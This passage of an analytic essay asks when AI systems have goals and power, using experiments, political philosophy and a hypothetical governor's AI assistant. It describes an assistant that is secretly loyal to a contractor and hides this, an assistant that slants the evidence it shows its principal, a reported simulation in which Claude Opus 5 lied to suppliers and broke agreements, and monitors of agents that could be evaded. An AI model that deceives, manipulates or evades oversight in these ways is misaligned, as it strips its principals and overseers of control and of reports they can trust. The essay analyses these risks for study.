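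These choices had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 newer models begin or complete the task they had chosen. The models usually avoided longer versions of tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than longer versions of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices described its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences did.

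But a coherent preference may not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first ranked seven models' preferences on topics such as political policies and lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted about 94% of the models' further choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write competition entries, such as essays and grant abstracts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. If the preferences worked like goals, the models should have written better entries for the outcomes they had ranked highly.

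Models did not write detectably better entries when the sponsor promised a high-ranked outcome rather than a lower-ranked one. Judges who could not see the promises preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was simply urged to do its best, they preferred its entry 76.8% of the time. The models might have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the promises did affect the work. Entries written to win funding for something harmful beat entries with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

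So far, the evidence that language models pursue goals people give them is much better than the evidence that they pursue goals of their own. A given goal is enough for steering, as it is for the bank's lending system.

### Characters and lasting goals

A deeper objection is that a language model only plays characters. It has learned to continue text, and with suitable instructions the same model will play a cautious doctor, a pirate or a salesman for either of two rival firms. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. On this view, any goals belong to the character, and nothing in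 the model keeps pursuing them when the character changes.

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives this view some support, because the models' preferences had so little effect outside the setting where they expressed them. Wang and colleagues' results could be evidence for lasting goals, because their models shared many preferences without being told to play a particular character. But those preferences might belong to the helpful assistant that the models have been trained to play by default.

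The objection is weaker against the claim that AI systems can steer. When a system playing a shop manager orders candles, real candles arrive. If its instructions had described a manager who disliked candles, the shop would have stocked something else. In both cases, the outcome depends on the character's aim, whether or not the system itself cares about candles.

The objection does show that we should look for the aim in the whole running system, which consists of a model, its instructions, its records and its tools. That system may have a definite aim, while the model by itself has too many possible ones. Luna is therefore a candidate for having goals, unlike its underlying model. Andon Labs could replace the model without changing Luna's goal of making a profit, much as a shop can change its manager and keep the same goal. Anyone who can rewrite the instructions can also replace the goal,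 which matters for deciding who holds the power.

### Companies and states

A company may pass the causal test, as Kenton and colleagues' price-setting example suggests, but it is similarly unclear where the goal is. Perhaps only the managers have goals, and "the company" is shorthand for them. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group forms views about the world, has goals and acts on both reasonably consistently.

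Their main argument concerns what happens when members vote on connected questions. Suppose three directors agree that their company should open a second shop if demand is strong and the loan is affordable, and otherwise should not.

| | Demand is strong | The loan is affordable | Open the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
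| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but most of them accept each reason for opening the second shop, and most reject opening it. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure that meets a few natural conditions can always prevent such inconsistency. To act consistently, the company might have its directors vote only on the reasons and base its decision on the results. It would then open the shop although two of its three directors think it shouldn't, so counting who wants the shop wouldn't reveal the company's decision.

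A company can pursue a goal without having a mind separate from those of its directors. People carry out everything the company does, and its procedures coordinate their work. The procedures can also keep a goal in place while the people and products change. Nokia, for example, began as a paper mill and later made rubber boots and mobile phones. If a company's procedures break down so that its divisions undermine one another, it passes the tests less well, and an observer will predict more by looking at the divisions.

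States are similar, and elections are a rough test of how their aims affect outcomes. After a change of government, largely the same tax offices and ministries may carry out a different programme. To the extent that they do, outcomes follow the state's new aims. A state in a civil war may have no common aim, even if each side has a clear one.

### Animals, markets and evolution

Psychologists have long tested whether animals act to get a particular result. In one kind of experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the rat dislike the food, for example by making it ill after it eats some. If the rat now presses the lever less, even before pressing has earned it any more of the food, it had been pressing to get the food. After a lot of training, rats often keep pressing out of habit. The same animal can therefore be more or less goal-directed in the same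 task.

In 1986, Wayne Hershberger tried something very like the causal test on chicks. He used a runway in which a food bowl moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast, so running towards the food drove it away and a chick could reach it by walking away. The chicks kept running towards the food. They find food in many ordinary situations, but they could not adapt when the usual effect of running was reversed.

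Markets also produce regular results, but this doesn't mean they pursue those results as goals. When there is a shortage of bread, the price rises, customers buy less and bakers bake more until the shortage ends. But higher prices can also attract buyers, as when people buy houses hoping to resell them. A shortage then still pushes the price up, which brings in more buyers and makes the shortage worse. A system that was trying to match supply to demand would lower the price in this case, but the market keeps raising it, like the thermostat connected to an air conditioner.

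Unlike the thermostat, the market has no dial for setting a goal. Nothing in the bread market could be set to feed the hungriest people first, so we can't ask what would happen if the market "wanted" that. A government could do it by rationing bread, but the outcome would then follow the government's aim. Buyers and sellers have aims too, and one who is large enough may steer the price. "The market wants lower interest rates" is best understood to mean that many traders hope for or expect them.

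Evolution is a harder case. If a hospital starts using a new antibiotic, bacteria may evolve resistance and continue reproducing by different means. This resembles the training process that Kenton and colleagues count as an agent. Evolution may therefore pass the causal test, with reproduction as its goal.

But evolution could not have had another goal. A farmer who breeds cows for milk could breed them for meat instead, and the herd would change. Natural selection always favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, including some mouse genes that spread even though they make males with two copies sterile. The second step of the argument therefore needs the condition that a goal-directed system can steer only if its goal could have been different. AI systems easily meet this condition, because people change the systems' goals all the time.

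### Copies of one model

Thousands of copies of one model can work at the same time, and an observer has to decide whether to count them as one actor or thousands. Similar behaviour doesn't make them one. When it starts to rain, everyone in a square may open an umbrella, but the crowd has not done anything together. Copies behave alike because they have the same training. Models from different developers are often alike too, so if similarity were enough, rival companies' models would come close to being a single actor. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as the models became more capable, probably because their training data overlap. When Wang and colleagues compared how pairs of models ranked types of question, the typical correlation was about 0.79, where 1 means the same order.

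Correlated behaviour can still have large effects. If every copy of a shopping assistant favours the same brand of shoe, that brand will sell more. This is the same kind of influence the river has, unless somebody trained the assistant to favour the brand, in which case that person may be steering the sales.

A shared goal isn't enough to make two actors a single agent either. Two strangers who both want to put out a fire are still two actors, at least until they coordinate, for example by passing buckets to each other. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a human and a robot with the same goal, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. They regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it in later work.

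Communication can help copies of a model pursue a common goal, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. One copy might negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, exchanging messages while pursuing opposite goals. Copies can also divide up work without exchanging any messages. If ten copies are each given a different number from one to ten and told to check the corresponding tenth of a long contract, they share a goal and will together cover the whole contract.

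The difference appears when a copy fails. If each copy completes its part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, they will finish the whole contract only about 35% of the time. Suppose instead that the copies can see one another's progress, and whenever one fails, another makes a second attempt with the same chance of success. They will then finish about 90% of the time. The group now adapts to reach its goal, whereas before no copy made up for another's failure. It is reasonable to call these copies one actor for the purpose of checking the contract, even if each also has other jobs.

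By this standard, Andon Labs' lead agent and its sub-agents could form one actor even if they ran on different models, as long as they covered for one another in pursuit of a common goal. Two copies of the same model working for different employers would be separate actors.

### Which candidates pass

The candidates differ in how well they adapt and in whether outcomes would follow a different aim.

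| Candidate | Adapts when its actions have different effects | Outcomes follow a different aim |
|---|---|---|
| River | No | No aim to change |
| Market | Its members do, but the whole often doesn't | No aim of its own |
| Evolution | Yes, over generations | No other aim is possible |
| Thermostat | Only if someone redesigns it | Yes, for one temperature |
| Rat or chick | Often, with surprising gaps | Yes, for a modest range of aims |
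| AI agent built on a language model | Often, with some distraction | Yes, for a wide range of instructions |
| Company or state | Yes, while its procedures work | Yes, for a wide range of aims |
| Copies that only behave alike | Each may, but the group doesn't | No shared aim |
| Copies that cover for one another | Yes | Yes, if their common goal changes |

Companies and states are the strongest non-human candidates, mainly because they can keep a goal for decades. AI agents can take on as many different goals as a company can, but it's less certain how long they keep them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Chiappetta and Mahari's scale for how firmly a system holds a goal. At level 0, the system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or over a short period.

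GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour on the grid fits level 2 fairly well, since it usually kept to its goal for the length of one task. An agent that runs a shop for months has to keep its goal for much longer. It can write its goal down and reread it each day, although Luna still needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself. A system that forgets its goal after an hour may steer a lot in that hour, but it will have little power over anything that takes a year.

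## Whose power is it when an AI system acts for someone

Most AI agents work towards goals set by a principal, the person or body they act for. Suppose a regional governor has sole authority over where to build a clinic and leaves the work to an AI assistant, which handles the budget, the permits and the contractors. The assistant is very capable and has never acted against her wishes. She wants the clinic in the eastern valley, so it will go there. But if the assistant had wanted the clinic in the western valley, it might have got it built there before she noticed. The assistant may already have power, or all the power may be the governor's.

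### Power in an obedient system

The argument that the assistant has power is that power can go unused. A general who has obeyed every order for thirty years still has a lot of power, which is why governments choose generals carefully. Abizadeh gives a more extreme example, a tyrant whose only aim is to carry out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant doesn't care what happens to his subjects, but their well-being depends entirely on what he does, and Abizadeh concludes that he exercises immense power over them. If so, an actor can obey someone else completely and still have power.

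The opposing argument is that a tyrant could stop listening to his adviser tomorrow, whereas training made the assistant obedient, and a system with other aims would be a different system. Similarly, someone could have made cannons from the steel in a bridge, but that doesn't make the bridge a weapon.

How remote another aim is depends on what would have to change. Someone would have to melt the bridge down to turn it into cannons, but an assistant that stopped obeying the governor could immediately use the same skills and the same access to the budget for another aim. It might stop obeying because someone retrained it, because an outsider hid instructions in a document it read, or because its training had taught it to obey only in situations like the ones its developer tried. None of these has to be likely for the assistant to have power, just as the general doesn't have to be likely to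 rebel. But if nothing short of building a new system could make it disobey, there is little reason to say that it has power of its own.

### The kindly master

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. Republicans, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, think a person is free only if nobody else can interfere in her choices at will. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. She can say what she likes only because he lets her. In Pettit's terms, the employer dominates her even if he never interferes.

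The classic example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, argue that the slave still acts only with his master's permission. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, adds that a slave will probably adapt his behaviour to suit his master because he expects trouble otherwise. The master then controls him without interfering.

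For Pettit, the master's good intentions don't free the slave, because the master could change his mind. Only an outside check would. But Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit also allows for an inner obstacle if it is disabling, as a phobia is. An AI assistant's obedience leaves its power intact if that obedience is like the master's kindness. But if it is more like a phobia, so that the assistant could not disobey no matter what reasons it had, then the assistant can't interfere at will, although someone who retrained it could.

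Simpson's main objection to Pettit concerns groups. He imagines three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with a slave alone, though any two could do so together. Even though all three are benevolent, the slave depends on their goodwill and would be wise to stay on good terms with them, so Simpson argues that by Pettit's standards they dominate him. But everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. If that is enough for domination, nobody can ever be free. The philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly objects that republicans worry about what happens in merely possible worlds.

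Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs in a park. Any two of her neighbours would succeed if they attacked her together, but even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do so unless each knew what the other wanted and they had some plan for meeting. Until then, they aren't able to attack her together, though they might *become* able to. Pettit makes the same distinction between what an existing agent can do and the possibility that such an agent will come to exist.

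Neither critic gives much support to the view that an obedient assistant has no power. Simpson's objection relies on groups having powers they have never used. He points out that holidaymakers who could form a human chain to save a swimmer have the power to do so before anyone links arms. Kolodny, as Pettit quotes him, accepts that having power over someone depends partly on what one *can* do to them. Both accept that unused power exists, and dispute whether it makes people unfree.

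Their objection does show that if we put no limit on what could have been different, everyone has power over everyone else, and we can't distinguish a master from a stranger in the park. Lovett and Pettit's reply suggests a limit that also works for AI systems. We can imagine the system having different aims, but not different access or abilities. The governor's assistant already controls the clinic's budget, so only its aims prevent it from misusing the money. It has no such power over the region's schools if someone would first have to give it access to their accounts.

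Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power. An assistant that doesn't realise its account can authorise payments can't yet make them at will, though with a different aim it might look for a way to pay someone and discover that its account allows it.

The same conditions apply to copies of a system. If a thousand governors use copies of one assistant, the copies could act together against the governors only if each knew what the others wanted and they had a common plan. But retraining could give all the copies the same new aim overnight, whereas the neighbours in the park would have to find and persuade one another.

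### Changing one aim at a time

Simpson describes a test that Kolodny suggested, without endorsing it, for whether one agent has power over another. We imagine that the first agent decides to interfere while everyone else's will stays the same, and see whether the interference happens. For a principal and an AI system, we can apply the test in both directions by changing the aim of one while keeping the other's the same, then swapping them. Each has power over an outcome to the extent that the outcome changes with its aim.

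We should hold fixed the system's most basic aim, such as doing what the governor wants. Its plan to build the clinic in the east follows from that aim and her wishes, so the plan can change when she changes her mind. If we held the plan fixed, she would seem to have no power over her assistant. Actions can also change. For example, a governor who still wants the clinic in the east may try to stop an assistant that starts building in the west.

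Suppose the assistant always succeeds unless she blocks it, and she blocks any plan she disagrees with if she notices it in time. She notices 90% of such plans in time if she supervises the assistant closely and 20% if she rarely checks. Without the assistant's help, she has a 30% chance of getting a clinic built where she wants it, and otherwise nobody builds one. At first she wants it in the east, so there is no chance of a clinic in the west. The table shows how many percentage points that chance rises when one of them comes to want the clinic in the west instead.

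| Assistant | Governor's aim changes | Assistant's aim changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient, closely supervised | 100 | 10 |
| Obedient, rarely checked | 100 | 80 |
| Selects what she reads | 100 | 80 |
| Secretly loyal to a contractor | 100, or 6 if he wants the east | 80 |
| Refuses to build in the west | 30 | 10 |
| Closely supervised, but its developer can retrain it | 100, or 30 if the developer withdraws it | 10 or less |

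These figures compare one aim with another, whereas a steering margin compares having an aim with having none. An assistant with no aim would do no work, so the steering margin would mostly measure how useful the assistant is to the governor.

### Five kinds of assistant

An obedient assistant under close supervision mostly passes on the governor's power. The clinic goes wherever she wants, and the assistant could do little if it wanted something else. If she rarely checks its work, the clinic still goes wherever she wants, so her figure stays at 100, but the assistant's rises from 10 to 80. An assistant's perfect record of obedience is therefore no evidence that she could stop it. She would have to test her supervision, for example by having someone plant an unauthorised plan and seeing whether she notices.

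The second kind of assistant only selects what the governor reads, and she makes the decision herself. She wants the clinic to treat as many patients as possible, which favours the east, but the west would be cheapest. If the assistant gives her a fair selection of studies, she will choose the west once she cares more about cost. But if the assistant selected studies to get the west chosen, it could use accurate but one-sided ones to convince her 80% of the time that the west would treat the most patients. Deciding that cost mattered more would then raise the west's chance only from 80% to 100%, whereas with a fair selection her priorities settled the choice.

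The governor would still sign every decision and would look in charge on paper. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options, as well as removing them, as interfering in their choice. Here, the governor and the assistant share power, and her share depends on whether she has other sources of information. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take back the job. A principal may lose all three abilities if an AI system understands her far better than she understands it.

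In the third case, someone has secretly trained the assistant to be loyal to a contractor. It obeys the governor unless the contractor cares about a decision, and it hides its disloyalty well enough that she would notice only 20% of the time. As long as the contractor doesn't care where the clinic goes, the assistant behaves exactly like an obedient one. If he came to want it in the west, the chance of it being built there would rise by 80 points. If he wanted it in the east and the governor came to want it in the west, she would have to notice the disloyalty and then get the clinic built without the assistant. With a 20% chance of noticing and a 30% chance of then getting it built, she would succeed 6% of the time.

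She therefore has power through the assistant only with the contractor's permission. She doesn't know this, but Pettit argues that people can be under someone's power without being aware of it and may realise it only afterwards.

The case is less clear if the contractor doesn't know about the assistant's loyalty either. On Pettit's view, he lacks the power to interfere because he doesn't know he has the means. But if the assistant works out what he wants and does it unasked, he is much like Abizadeh's godfather, whose henchmen serve him without orders. The clinic's location would change with his wishes, so the steering definition gives him power over it.

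Changing only the governor's and the assistant's aims would not reveal the contractor's power. The test has to include everyone whose wishes the assistant might follow, which is difficult when the assistant's loyalty is secret. An investigator could start with the people who could have influenced the assistant's training.

The fourth assistant refuses to build the clinic in the west because this would mean evicting a village. If the governor came to want the west, she would have to act without the assistant, and her chance of getting the clinic there would be only 30%. If the assistant dropped its objection and wanted the west while she still wanted the east, she would probably block it, so its chance would be 10%. But if they both wanted the west, the clinic would certainly go there. Measuring power by changing one aim at a time therefore misses much of the power they have together.

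Simpson makes this criticism of Kolodny's test. In one of his examples, a president, a defence minister and a military chief must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear strike. If nobody wants to launch, changing one person's mind has no effect, so none of them seems to have the power to launch. Simpson therefore adds a second test, which changes the wills of everyone who could act together. In the clinic example, the governor and the assistant share the power to build easily in the west, and either can refuse to help the other. The same kind of refusal could restrain someone trying to seize control of a country.

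An AI system's refusal may express someone else's power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses an AI system that won't use gendered language in an email draft because it was trained not to. The paper argues that if such a restriction coerces the user, the main coercer is whoever set it. The same may be true of the clinic. If the developer would have removed the assistant's objection to evictions had the developer disagreed with it, the developer has the veto and the assistant passes it on. But the veto belongs to the assistant in a much stronger sense if the objection arose unexpectedly in training and the developer cannot remove it.

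In the final case, the developer can retrain the assistant at will. A developer that wanted the clinic in the west could give the assistant that aim, but would get only what the assistant could achieve. Retraining it this way would raise the west's chance by 10 points if the governor supervised closely and by 80 if she rarely checked. The right-hand column therefore shows how much power is available to anyone who can set the assistant's aim, including a developer, a secret master or a thief who takes over its account.

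The developer can also withdraw the assistant, which would reduce the governor's chance of getting what she wants from 100% to 30%, so most of her power over the clinic is permitted power, like the assistant's. But both depend on timing. If retraining takes six months and the builders start next week, the developer can't use it to move this clinic.

### How permission works

An actor whose power is permitted can still have a lot of it. A manager may hire and fire hundreds of people even though the owner could reverse her decisions, and the people she fires may never get the owner's attention. The owner limits her power only if the owner would find out in time and could stop her.

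Suppose a developer would notice 90% of a system's unauthorised plans and could stop 80% of those it noticed. The developer could then stop 72% of all the plans. The system would carry out the other 28% whatever the developer chose, so its power to do so isn't permitted power. Saying that the developer "can switch it off at any time" doesn't distinguish the plans the developer could stop from those it couldn't. Rost argues that a legal right to shut down a governing AI system is not enough, because the people who hold that right must also have the abilities needed to use it.

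A developer that leaves an AI system running because it is profitable is giving permission, since it could decide otherwise. But if hospitals depend on the system and would close without it, the developer may find it almost impossible to switch the system off, even if the switch works. The system's power would then be close to independent, although nobody designed it to resist being switched off.

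### Counting one power twice

The governor who rarely checks her obedient assistant has a power figure of 100, and the assistant has a figure of 80. Adding the two would be double counting, because both figures refer to the same clinic.

The two figures describe different situations, because the governor's assumes that the assistant is helping her and the assistant's assumes that she would try to stop it. If the governor and the assistant wanted different valleys, the assistant would get its way 80% of the time and the governor only 6%. If she supervised it closely, the assistant would succeed 10% of the time and she would succeed 27% of the time. In the remaining 63% of cases, she would block its plan but fail to carry out her own. Supervision therefore gives her much more power to stop the assistant than to achieve what she wants.

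Double counting becomes more serious when there are many systems. If a governor has a thousand obedient assistants, an observer could list 1,001 powerful actors and conclude that power in the region is widely spread, when one person is directing everything. An observer who listed only the governor would avoid this mistake but overlook what might happen if someone else gained control of the assistants.

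It is better to count each ability to bring about an outcome once, then list who could direct it and under what conditions. The governor now directs the assistant's ability to build clinics. The developer could direct it after retraining the assistant. The assistant would direct it independently if its aims changed without anyone choosing this and nobody stopped it. So a fully obedient system has power in the sense that if it had other aims, outcomes would follow them. But if only other people can give it those aims, this power is also theirs, and counting the system as an additional rival to them would be misleading.

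Two actors have separate powers when they have separate means. If the health ministry could also build the clinic using its own staff, removing the assistant would take away most of the governor's power but leave the ministry's unchanged.

### Controlling motivations and controlling options

In an essay on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to keep an AI agent from seeking power people don't want it to have. Motivation control shapes what the agent wants, while option control shapes the choices it faces, including how likely each is to succeed and what happens if it fails.

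Making the governor's assistant more loyal would be motivation control. It would make the assistant less likely to turn against her but would not change what it could do if it turned. If she rarely checked its work, its figure would still be 80. Requiring a second person to approve every payment would be option control, and it might reduce the figure to 10. The domination dispute involves the same distinction, between a kinder master and a master who is checked from outside.

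But not all option control reduces an agent's power. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how satisfied she is with her life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught. If she cares only about the average result, and being caught would be as bad for her as losing $8 million, trying is worth $1 million to her. If a harsher penalty made being caught as bad as losing $12 million, trying would be worth minus $1 million, and she wouldn't try. But she would still have a 50% chance of getting the money if she tried, so her power to take it would be the same. Better security that cut her chance to 5% would reduce both her power to take the money and her incentive to try.

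Carlsmith thinks that writers on alignment have focused too much on the extremes, such as AI systems that we could trust with any amount of power, or safeguards that would work however bad a system's motivations were. In everyday life, people combine limits on options with efforts to shape motivations, for example by making crimes difficult to commit and teaching children that crime is wrong. Combining them makes sense for preventing harm, since either may work when the other fails. But the two approaches have different effects on who has power. A company that had complete control over its system's motivations, and did nothing to limit the system's options, would have all of the system's power at its disposal.

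Option control also becomes harder as systems become more capable. Carlsmith describes a superintelligent system so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world in many ways. Blocking some of them would make little difference, so people's safety would depend almost entirely on the system's motivations. He uses "global vulnerability" for the broader situation in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it, because efforts to restrict their options succeed, or because of some combination of the two. He thinks global vulnerability will be much harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated.

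If humanity's position depended on the AI systems' choices, human power would itself be permitted power, even if people still elected governments, owned companies and gave the systems orders that they carried out perfectly. Applying Pettit's view, Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. They would be in the same position as the slave of a kindly master.

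## What present AI systems can steer, and what happens when they are opposed

What AI systems can do now determines whether people already depend on their goodwill in this way. The third step of the argument is that some AI systems are goal-directed and steer robustly. The grid and block experiments gave some support to the claim that they are goal-directed, since language models often adapted their behaviour to reach a goal that researchers had set. But those tasks were short, and nobody tried to stop the models. Other results from 2025 and 2026 involve harder tasks, longer periods and real people.

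A high score on a task shows capability, but it is evidence of robust steering only if the result would have changed to match a different goal and the system would still have succeeded against opposition. The source of the goal also matters, because a system that steers well for the people who use it may have no goals of its own.

### Longer tasks

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR uses more than a hundred tasks and times paid professionals as they attempt most of them. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's success to the time humans need, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

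In early 2025, the best models had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interprets METR's result as showing that this model "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR rejects that interpretation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model that completes a task that takes a person 16 hours may have pursued its goal for only a few hours. The time horizon therefore does not show that an agent could pursue a goal for months, as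 Luna has to.

It is better evidence about the range of aims, because each task has its own goal and the same model acts differently depending on the goal. Nobody else is working on the task, so it stays undone unless the model aims to complete it, and the steering margin equals the success rate. The 50% time horizon is therefore the task length at which the margin averages 0.5. The margin varies widely between tasks of similar length, so this average is a poor guide to any particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

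The test conditions also favour the models. The tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from different starting points. The time horizon therefore measures capability at assigned goals, without an opponent who wants the model to fail.

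### Changing people's minds

Tasks that involve other people are harder to steer because those people may want something else. The invented canvassing system has a close real counterpart in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a person. Afterwards, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a language model about a neutral topic. This group is close to the baseline in the steering margin, because the model had no aim concerning the policy.

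| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They could win a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI system still led them by 4.1 points after the coaching.

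Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

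In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The amounts are small, but they show that the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers.

These results are evidence of steering toward an assigned goal, since the models argued for positions they were given. The evidence would be stronger if some models had argued against the same proposals. The models would probably have moved opinion the other way if instructed, since they succeeded on all ten issues, but the experiments don't show this directly.

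Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of people. But participants had agreed to take part, and nobody was trying to persuade them of the opposite view at the same time. In an election, both sides might use similar systems. Suppose one system would raise support for a policy by 13 points, its rival would lower it by 13, and the effects add up. If every voter talks to both, support stays where it was. Each system still has a margin of 13 points, because support would move that far in its rival's favour if voters talked only to the rival, but an observer who looked only at the result would conclude that neither system had any power.

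The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. An AI system could therefore have considerable power over an imminent vote but, unless it keeps talking to voters, very little over their beliefs a year later.

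### Running a business

Running a business gives an agent many chances to go wrong over a longer period. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, which appear in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, told it that it owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products. Anthropic said it came close to success but failed in some curious ways. By that August, Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents made all the business decisions, and people could restock the machines for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Stores and cafes followed within a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026).

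Simulations allow closer comparisons. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. It must manage stock, prices and daily fees while dealing with suppliers who may try to exploit it. The score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The benchmark tests whether an agent can pursue one goal through thousands of smaller decisions, which METR's tasks mostly do not.

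In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete in a simulation. Each managed a vending machine on the same street and could email the others under a pseudonym. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model also broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, and lied to suppliers.

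The agents in this competition faced opponents who adapted, so it is better evidence of robustness than a time horizon is. But the rivals and suppliers wanted better deals for themselves, which is milder opposition than trying to take the business away from the agent.

Claude Opus 5's assigned goal was to make money, and breaking the agreements was a way to do that, so the broken agreements don't show that it had goals of its own. A further test could give the same model a different goal, such as selling as many drinks as possible without losing money, and see whether it still deceived its rivals. If it did so even when deception no longer helped, it would be following a habit, or possibly a goal that nobody had assigned.

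Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real shop. Andon Market lost money at first, but it can't be compared directly with a simulated vending machine because it has a lease, paid staff and human customers. Luna also has only permitted power there, because Andon Labs can intervene.

### Research under supervision

AI research is a more consequential enterprise because its products include more capable AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of this work Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On this scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

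The index covers real work, but Anthropic compiled it from its own internal records, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than its steering margin. If people choose the question and Claude does most of the work after that, the research still goes where the people want. Claude then has power mainly in the sense that the obedient assistant did, because it might have taken the research somewhere else if it had a different aim.

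How far it could have taken the research depends on supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Because the agents mostly did as instructed, this rate doesn't show how many unwanted actions the monitor would have caught if the agents had been trying to get past it.

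Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. People might be examining each step carefully, which would leave the agents little freedom. Or they might be too busy to answer promptly, and then approve most requests quickly when they do. The article describes human attention as a major limitation, which makes the second explanation plausible.

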